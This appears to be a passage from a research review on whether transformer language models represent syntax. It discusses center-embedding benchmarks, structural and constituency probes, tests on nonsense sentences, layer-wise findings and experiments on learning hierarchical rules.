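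Lampinen (2024) objected that the comparison with people was unfair. As Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language*, the human participants received instructions, examples and feedback before the test, while the models received only the test sentence. Lampinen gave two versions of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla a few example sentences before each test item. According to Lappin, with two examples, the version with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The version with 70 billion parameters outperformed people on almost all the structures, and both versions improved further with eight examples.

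Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data. Millière reports that even trained participants seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw a difficult structure. So people may also need practice with these sentences before they do well.

Two examples can hardly teach a model English agreement, so Chinchilla must already have learned most of what the task requires. The examples could still have encouraged a shortcut, such as making the first verb agree with the second noun. Either way, the reply weakens the claim that transformers cannot process such sentences, but it provides little evidence about nesting deeper than the levels tested.

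### Questions about sentences with up to six embedded clauses

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a benchmark with 360 sentences and 9,720 questions. Each sentence has one to six center-embedded relative clauses. Half the sentences are plausible, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". The other half are implausible because each noun takes verbs that normally go with another noun in the sentence, so a doctor might patrol while a police officer cross-examines someone.

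When DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered directly, average accuracy fell from about 80% with one embedded clause to between 24% and 52% with six. The table gives Claude's accuracy in percent on the easiest questions, which ask who did what to whom.

| Embedded clauses | Plausible, direct answer | Implausible, direct answer | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
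|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 51.0 | 99.5 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

For direct answers, accuracy on plausible sentences hardly changes beyond two clauses, while accuracy on implausible sentences keeps falling. This suggests Claude relied more on meaning as the structure became harder to follow. Guessing from meaning is often right for plausible sentences but gives the wrong noun for implausible ones, so the gap between the columns includes both effects.

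The harder questions are less informative about depth because some ask for the whole chain of events that led to an action, so the correct answer gets longer with each clause. When Claude answered the hardest questions about plausible sentences directly, its accuracy fell from 44.5% with one clause to 18.0% with six. Plausibility did not always help. When asked about the consequences of someone's involvement, the models did better on implausible sentences (20.4% correct) than on plausible ones (14.8%), perhaps because familiar associations led them to a wrong chain of events.

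CenterBench does not separate depth from length. With one-word verbs, its sentences grow from 7 words with one embedded clause to 27 with six. Moving each sentence's relative clauses to the end, as in the example about the boy, the dog and the cat, would keep the words and remove the center embedding. If a model still got worse as these sentences grew, its trouble would be with the number of participants and events rather than with nesting.

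The comparison with people is too small to show how they handle deeper nesting. Volunteers answered questions about eight sentences, one plausible and one implausible at each of the first four levels, with three people per sentence. Their accuracy on the plausible sentences was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72%. Each figure comes from 18 answers about a single sentence, so accuracy may have risen at the fourth level only because that sentence was easier.

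All of these pretrained models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Researchers also cannot say exactly how deeply the training text was nested. Lakretz and colleagues cite a 2007 estimate by Karlsson that natural text typically has no more than two levels of nesting, so six levels are probably deeper than almost anything in the training data, but only an artificial grammar lets an experimenter verify this.

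### How quickly deep strings thin out

One possible cause of the failures is that deep strings are rare. In the nested-parentheses grammar, a group has more than k levels with probability 0.8ᵏ.

| Depth | Groups that exceed it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 9 |
| 20 | 1 in 87 |
| 50 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 4.9 billion |
| 200 | 1 in 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |

The deepest of a million groups has about 62 levels, and training on ten times as much text adds only about ten more levels. The 256-token window also limits depth, since a complete group with 128 levels has 257 tokens. Long strings are much more common than deep ones. By a rough estimate, one string in 700 has more than 200 tokens, mostly because it contains many groups.

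The model handles flat contexts better than deep ones, even though the flat ones are far rarer as exact sequences. About 1.4% of strings begin with 20 opening parentheses, while only about one in 10¹⁷ begins with 20 copies of (a). The difference probably comes from how rare the depth is in training. A flat context repeats a common situation, the end of a group at depth one, but a deep context puts the model in a situation it has rarely or never encountered.

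Training on more examples of nesting may not be enough either. Lakretz and colleagues cite experiments on an extension of bracket languages in which recurrent networks, an older type of language model, were trained on up to five levels of nesting and still failed at greater depths.

### Position encodings, layers and shallow cues

Poorly trained position encodings are another possible cause, but the evidence counts against them. With a learned absolute encoding, the vectors for positions near the end of the window may receive little training. This should raise the error in flat contexts first, because a flat context with i groups has 3i tokens and a deep context with i levels has only i. In the prefix experiment, putting six copies of (a) in front moved the deep part 18 positions to the right, and the error hardly changed. The sentences in the English tests are also far shorter than the models'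 windows.

A network might also have too few layers to process the nesting. The formal limits discussed earlier make this plausible for very deep strings, and in *Stagewise and interpretable emergence*, three-layer models failed to reach the final loss on a grammar with three rounds of rules. A lack of layers doesn't explain the parentheses result, because the correct prediction requires only the last token. It also doesn't explain the agreement errors well, because all four GPT-2 models, which have between 12 and 48 layers, failed in the same condition on a sentence with one embedded clause.

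Schulz and colleagues conjecture that, with the right weights, a network as small as theirs could model the nested-parentheses grammar up to a very high depth. If so, the problem would be that training does not find those weights. Their experiments do not test this conjecture.

Reliance on shallow cues has the most support in English. It fits the growing effect of plausibility in CenterBench, and it appears directly in some of the models' written reasoning. In one case, Gemini matched a bicycle with "cycled around" because the combination made sense, although the syntax required "orbited". Agreement with the nearest noun doesn't fully explain the GPT-2 errors, because the models did not fall below chance when the inner subject was plural and its neighbors were singular. All the models showed a bias toward plural verbs, which probably contributed.

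The results for models with reasoning are compatible with both explanations for the errors, too few layers and reliance on shallow cues. Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that each generated token becomes part of the input for later steps, so written reasoning gives a model more computation and a record of intermediate results. Claude's accuracy on implausible sentences with six embedded clauses rose from 43.0% to 91.9% when it could reason first. It could have used the extra steps to work through the clauses one by one, or to check an initial guess based on meaning.

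### Separating the explanations

Boman proposes a test that avoids some of these problems but reports no results. The model would receive a prefix such as "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised", and the experimenter would compare the probabilities of "was" and "were" as the next word. Using matched sentence templates, the test would independently vary the nesting depth and whether each noun is singular or plural, and it would include depths absent from training.

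An artificial grammar would allow even tighter control. Researchers could train models on parentheses nested at most ten levels deep, then test them on complete groups with eleven or more levels and on flat strings of the same length. They could measure the effect of rarity by adding a small, known number of deeper groups to the training text, and test the other two architectural explanations by varying the number of layers and the position encoding separately. To include shallow cues, the grammar could have several types of bracket, with one type usually nested inside another in the training text. A model that had learned the matching rule should close the brackets correctly even when a test string reversed the usual nesting.

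## Comparison with syntax in pretrained language models

Four years before the cfg3 experiments, researchers were already looking for syntax trees in pretrained models, which learn from a large general body of natural text before anyone adapts them to a task. Several findings from artificial grammars have counterparts in pretrained models, but these are harder to interpret, partly because English words have meanings and English sentences have no agreed parse.

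### Trees as distances between words

Much of the early work used dependency trees, which link words directly to each other instead of grouping them into phrases. In "the woman saw the dog", the verb links to "woman" and "dog", and each noun links to its "the". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path connecting them. The words "saw" and the second "the" are next to each other in the sentence but two links apart in the tree.

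Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a linear transformation of the hidden states could reproduce these distances. Their structural probe consists of a matrix B. For words u and v with hidden states hᵤ and hᵥ, the predicted distance is

d(u, v) = ‖B(hᵤ − hᵥ)‖²

The experimenter fits B on sentences with known trees. For a new sentence, the probe gives a distance for every pair of words. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) explains that a standard algorithm then finds the tree that links all the words with the smallest total distance.

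The square in the formula matters because without it, no arrangement of points can match a tree in which some word has three neighbors. Squared distances can match any tree, given one dimension per link. Suppose "saw" is at the origin and the four links are perpendicular unit vectors a, b, c and d. Then "woman" is at a, its "the" is at a + b, "dog" is at c, and the second "the" is at c + d. The difference between the two copies of "the" is a + b − c − d, which has a squared length of 4, the number of links between them.

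Hewitt and Manning found suitable transformations for BERT and for ELMo, an older recurrent model, but not for their baselines. As *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) recounts, researchers then found that a single probe could recover tree distances from a multilingual version of BERT in every language they tested.

The structural probe doesn't recover the type or direction of a syntactic link. According to *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models*, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2024) used a polar probe to show that the direction from one word's vector to another's encodes the syntactic relation between the words, though nobody understands how training produces this arrangement.

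Researchers still use the 2019 method on large language models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) fits a separate structural probe for every layer, with 64 dimensions, enough to represent any tree of up to 65 words exactly. It compares the predicted distance between chosen words across constructions, such as bare and infinitival clauses. This uses the probe to measure distinctions that its training labels may not contain. Any difference found this way still needs a control for meaning, for reasons given below.

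### Phrases and their labels

Constituency probes look for labelled phrases, so they are closer to the cfg3 experiments than dependency probes are. A dependency tree of "the woman saw the dog" groups "the woman" and "the dog" but has no unit for the verb phrase "saw the dog". In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) found that 97% of the dependency groups in the Penn Treebank also appear in the constituency trees, but only 54% of the constituency groups appear in the dependency trees.

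The tree probe that Zhao and colleagues used on grammar-trained models comes from *Parsing as Pretraining* (Vilares, Strzyz and colleagues, 2020). The original version also predicts the label of each phrase. It reached an F1 of 78.2 on the Penn Treebank with a single linear layer on BERT's final hidden states and BERT's weights frozen.

Arps and colleagues gave their linear classifiers the hidden states of two neighboring words, taken from every third layer. This raised BERT's score to 80.4, and RoBERTa scored 82.6. A version of BERT that kept its trained word vectors but had random transformer weights scored 51.4. The gap of about 30 points is consistent with the main finding from cfg3, that training on strings alone produces hidden states from which a linear function can recover phrases.

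The size of the remaining error is less informative than it is for cfg3, because a wrong answer in English could come from the network, the probe or the treebank. Arps and colleagues also compared the trees from different models and found considerable differences. The trees from XLNet, another pretrained transformer, matched RoBERTa's with an F1 of only 81.8. When they trained the RoBERTa probe twice, the two sets of trees matched with an F1 of 96.3, so noise in the probe explains little of the difference.

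Their probes were more accurate at naming the smallest phrase that contains two words when those words were far apart. In that case the phrase is usually a whole clause, so a probe can do well by predicting "S". High accuracy near the root is similarly uninformative in cfg3f.

### Sentences without meaning

Meaning can help a probe predict the structure of an English sentence. In "she ate the soup with a spoon", for example, the probe can attach "with a spoon" to "ate" because spoons are used for eating.

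Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". Each invented word kept the inflection of the word it replaced, so the correct tree stayed the same. They trained probes for the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa on ordinary sentences, then tested them on both ordinary and altered sentences.

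One probe was trained to predict links rather than distances. Its share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points on the nonsense sentences, but BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used only fixed word vectors and positions.

The structural probe started with a smaller lead. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and outputs the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking every word to the next.

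The models may still represent syntax despite these drops, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not claim otherwise. A probe trained on ordinary sentences may learn to rely on meaning even if the hidden states also contain the tree. Ruling this out would require training the probe on nonsense too, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not have enough invented words to do so. Besides lacking meaning, invented words are new to the model, so it has to infer from their endings and context whether they are nouns or verbs.

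Arps and colleagues avoid both problems. They replaced up to two thirds of the words with real words that occur elsewhere in the same syntactic role, and both trained and tested their probes on the altered sentences. The table gives the labelled F1 in percent. In the nonsense text, two thirds of the words are replaced.

| Model | Ordinary training and test | Nonsense training, ordinary test | Nonsense training and test |
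|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 82.6 | 78.3 | 72.8 |
| XLNet | 80.5 | 75.4 | 69.9 |
| BERT | 80.4 | 74.6 | 69.6 |
| DistilBERT | 79.9 | 74.8 | 69.7 |
| BERT with random weights | 51.4 | 48.0 | 44.7 |

RoBERTa's score falls by about ten points, but the random network's score also falls, so RoBERTa's lead shrinks only from 31 points to 28. Most of the gain from pretraining therefore remains when the sentences lose their meaning. This estimate could be too high, because a third of the original words remain and can still give hints, or too low, because some of the altered sentences are no longer grammatical.

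A raw probe score from an English model reflects a mix of syntax, meaning, word classes and the typical shape of English trees. The gap between trained and untrained networks' probe scores on nonsense text is a much better estimate of the syntax that training added. Zhao and colleagues recovered parse trees from RoBERTa models trained on synthetic grammars, which shows that a masked model can learn such trees without any meaning to learn from. This doesn't settle how far BERT's trees depend on meaning, because a model trained on English can use both syntax and meaning.

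Arps and colleagues also ranked individual neurons by their importance to the probe. Training the probe on nonsense instead of ordinary text changed the ranking greatly, and they conclude that different neurons capture syntax and meaning. The evidence for this is thin, because probes trained on randomly chosen neurons did almost as well as probes trained on the top-ranked ones. The information is therefore highly redundant, and small differences in training could change the ranking.

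### Middle layers and late layers

In the varying-tree grammar experiments, probes could identify the highest nonterminals from around the middle layer onward, and accuracy then stayed level. In pretrained models, accuracy also rises, but then it declines. Arps and colleagues trained probes to label the smallest phrase containing two given words. They got the best results from layers 4 and 5 of RoBERTa and layers 6 to 8 of BERT, and worse results from the last layers of all their models. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) cites a related finding by Tenney and colleagues (2019) that BERT's representations progress from properties of words to syntax and then to meaning.

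Arps and colleagues attribute the decline to the pretraining task, which influences the last layers most. That would also explain why there is no decline with the artificial grammar, where the model predicts each token from a vocabulary of eight. A model of English predicts from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and the information needed for this may displace the phrase labels. Nobody has tested this explanation, for example by giving an artificial grammar a larger vocabulary.

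*Stagewise and interpretable emergence* compares its own results with a study of much larger models, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*. They studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and treated every contribution to a hidden state as an edge in a graph. A 100-token input to a model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives about five million edges. Their method has three steps:

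1. Begin at the final hidden state of the last token, and keep adding the available edge that makes up the largest share of the signal arriving at its destination.
2. Stop at a chosen number of edges and set all the others to zero.
3. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the complete model.

About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most probable token. In one of the models, roughly 80% of those edges were in the earlier layers. With 1% of the edges, the reduced network recovered 40% to 60% of the probability mass. Adding more edges gradually recovered the rest. These additional edges were mostly in later layers, and an increasing share belonged to attention heads.

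Both studies therefore describe later layers that refine a prediction. Kervadec and colleagues did not measure syntax, so the resemblance does not extend to it. The small early core in the large models could be doing something much simpler than building nonterminals, since it works best on frequent words. More frequent words tended to need less computation to predict, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.45 depending on the model.

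Choosing edges by size also doesn't guarantee that they cause the prediction, as Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge. How sparse the computation looks may depend on the method. Their paper reports pervasive sparsity, but *Sparse or Dense?* (2026), a paper from a few months earlier with Kervadec as contact author, found no evidence of pervasive sparse computation.

An experiment by Csordás and colleagues (2026), which Kervadec and colleagues cite, is a better match for the two halves. Skipping the second half of a model's layers barely changed the representations needed to predict tokens beyond the next one. This is the expected result if the first half builds the structure of the sentence and the second half predicts the next token. But the result would be the same if the first half built any other information that matters for later tokens, such as the topic.

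### Changing the hidden states

Only an intervention can show whether a model uses the information in its hidden states, as the adjective feature found by Menon and colleagues illustrates.

The clearest evidence that a pretrained model uses the syntax it encodes comes from the experiment described earlier. Ravfogel and colleagues edited BERT's encoding of relative clauses, and its choice of verb form shifted as English grammar predicts. For example, in "The keys that the man holds are old", "holds" is inside the relative clause and must agree with "man", while "are" is outside it and must agree with "keys". Changing a verb's encoding from outside to inside the clause should therefore favor agreement with "man".

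The result is informative because the choice of verb shifts toward agreement with the noun that the altered structure calls for. Random damage to a hidden state could also change the verb, but it would not be expected to favor that noun. The experiment therefore shows that later computation depends on a syntactic property and uses it appropriately. But knowing whether a word is inside a relative clause is only a small part of a parse, so the experiment does not show that BERT has built a whole tree or that it combines spans as a parsing algorithm would.

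Other researchers have tried to isolate circuits, small parts of a network that account for particular behaviors. Kervadec and colleagues list subject-verb agreement among the successes, but *Stagewise and interpretable emergence* notes that recovering circuits more generally remains difficult and often requires manual work and human judgment. Agreement is unusually easy to study this way because two sentences can differ in a single noun and the answer is one of two verb forms. There is no equally simple contrast for a complete parse.

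Experimenters can also intervene on the input, as in structural priming, where a sentence with one construction makes another sentence with the same construction more probable. Jumelet (2024) studies this effect in *Finding Structure in Language Models* and concludes that abstract structure affects the models' predictions. Priming does not show which hidden states carry that structure.

So far, this is the only property for which the evidence is stronger in models trained on natural text than in grammar-trained models, because the search described earlier found no experiment that edits a phrase-level nonterminal in a grammar-trained model.

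### When transformers learn the hierarchical rule

Pretrained models learn from so much varied text that it is hard to tell which part taught them syntax. Millière sees controlled learning conditions and interventions as the way to make such models informative about language acquisition. Researchers get that control by training small transformers on simplified English, often to turn statements into questions.

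Two rules can turn the statement "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" into the question "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The dog that can swim will chase the cat". The hierarchical rule correctly gives "Will the dog that can swim chase the cat?", while the linear rule gives "Can the dog that swim will chase the cat?" If the training questions fit both rules, testing the model on sentences where the rules differ shows which one it has learned.

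*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran et al., 2024) compared five training objectives on five tasks of this type, including forming German questions and changing active sentences to passive. Only causal language modeling consistently led to the hierarchical rule. Another objective differed only in that the model was trained to predict the answer but not the input statement, so the advantage of causal language modeling seems to come from predicting the statement too.

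Ahuja and colleagues removed attention heads from the resulting models and found one subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule and another that followed the linear rule. Both persisted throughout training, even when the full model followed only one rule. After they added training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, the two subnetworks no longer coexisted.

To explain the preference, they compared two kinds of grammar for the training sentences, one hierarchical and one that builds sentences strictly from left to right. They scored each grammar on its simplicity and its fit to the data. Transformers tended to generalize hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar scored higher, and did not in a case where the left-to-right grammar scored higher. This is a correlation across a few datasets, but it suggests that a preference for trees depends on the training text and is not built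 into the architecture.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, looked for the training sentences that lead models to learn the hierarchical rule. The standard training set for the question task also contains statements that the model only has to repeat. Some of these are center-embedded, meaning they have a relative clause in the middle, as in "The dog that can swim will chase the cat". None of 50 training runs learned the hierarchical rule when the researchers removed all the center-embedded statements, but most runs did when every repeated statement was center-embedded.

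A weakness of this comparison is that the test sentences are also center-embedded, so models trained without such sentences had to handle an unfamiliar kind of sentence as well as choose a rule. A second experiment, on changing verbs from past to present tense, is more convincing. The researchers mixed center-embedded sentences with sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here". With only 5% center-embedded sentences, most runs scored below chance on new sentences of the second, familiar type, because they made the verb agree with the nearest noun. When the share rose to 50%, most runs succeeded on both types.

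The two papers' findings are consistent. A model needs syntax to predict a sentence the first time, but not to repeat it once it is in the input. A relative clause of unknown length between subject and verb also makes short-range patterns unreliable. This would explain why center-embedded sentences help and why training on the input matters.

Qin and colleagues also found that training runs differed widely, although every model was perfect on new sentences of the kind it was trained on. On sentences where the rules give different answers, some runs settled at 100%, some at 0%, and others kept switching between the two. Models trained on mixed data could reach any of these outcomes, depending on their random starting point. The cfg3 grammars allow less variation of this kind, because no simple shortcut comes close to the best possible loss. Natural text is more like the mixed data, because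 the nearest noun is usually the subject.

Even these conclusions may not transfer directly to pretrained models. Cloze completion, or filling gaps, was one of the training objectives that did not reliably lead to the hierarchical rule. BERT and RoBERTa also learn by filling gaps, yet probes recover phrases from them well. They were trained on far more varied text, with gaps anywhere in it, so the small-scale result about objectives may depend on the narrowness of the tasks.

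### Obstacles to a direct inference

The correct syntactic labels are known for text generated from a synthetic grammar, but for English, researchers have to choose a labeling scheme. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* describes a comparison of two dependency schemes in which probes of BERT and ELMo scored higher with one scheme in most languages, even though the hidden states were the same. A probe's score on English therefore depends partly on the chosen scheme, and a low score does not necessarily mean that the model has not learned syntactic structure.

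Claims about the layer or training stage at which each level appears are hard to extend from cfg3f to English. In cfg3f, every token has an ancestor at each level, so one can say that level 3 appears later than level 5. English has no such fixed levels. A noun phrase can contain a whole clause, which contains more noun phrases, and the root of a two-word sentence is closer to the words than many phrases in a long sentence are. The closest equivalent would be to order phrases by length or by height in the tree, and either would give different results for different sentences.

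The rules of cfg3 are also equally likely, while English uses some constructions often and others rarely. A model of English could memorize the common constructions and parse only the rest, or it could parse the common ones well and the rest badly. Experiments on cfg3 cannot show which happens, but experiments on a grammar with very unequal rule probabilities could.

Differences in model size matter less for the older comparisons than for the recent ones. The standard BERT has about the same number of layers and hidden width as the small GPT-2 trained on cfg3f. The models in Kervadec and colleagues' study have roughly 80 to 160 times as many parameters as that GPT-2. The extra parameters could encode a more complete parser or a larger set of shortcuts, and results from small models don't show which.

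Researchers could narrow these gaps by applying the same probes and edits to a matched pair of models, one trained on natural sentences and the other on text from a grammar fitted to those sentences. Jumelet and Zuidema have already trained such pairs to compare their perplexities. If both models gave the same result, explaining it would not require meaning or the peculiarities of natural text. Experimenters could investigate any differences by adding properties of English to the grammar one at a time, starting with the tendency of particular words to occur together.
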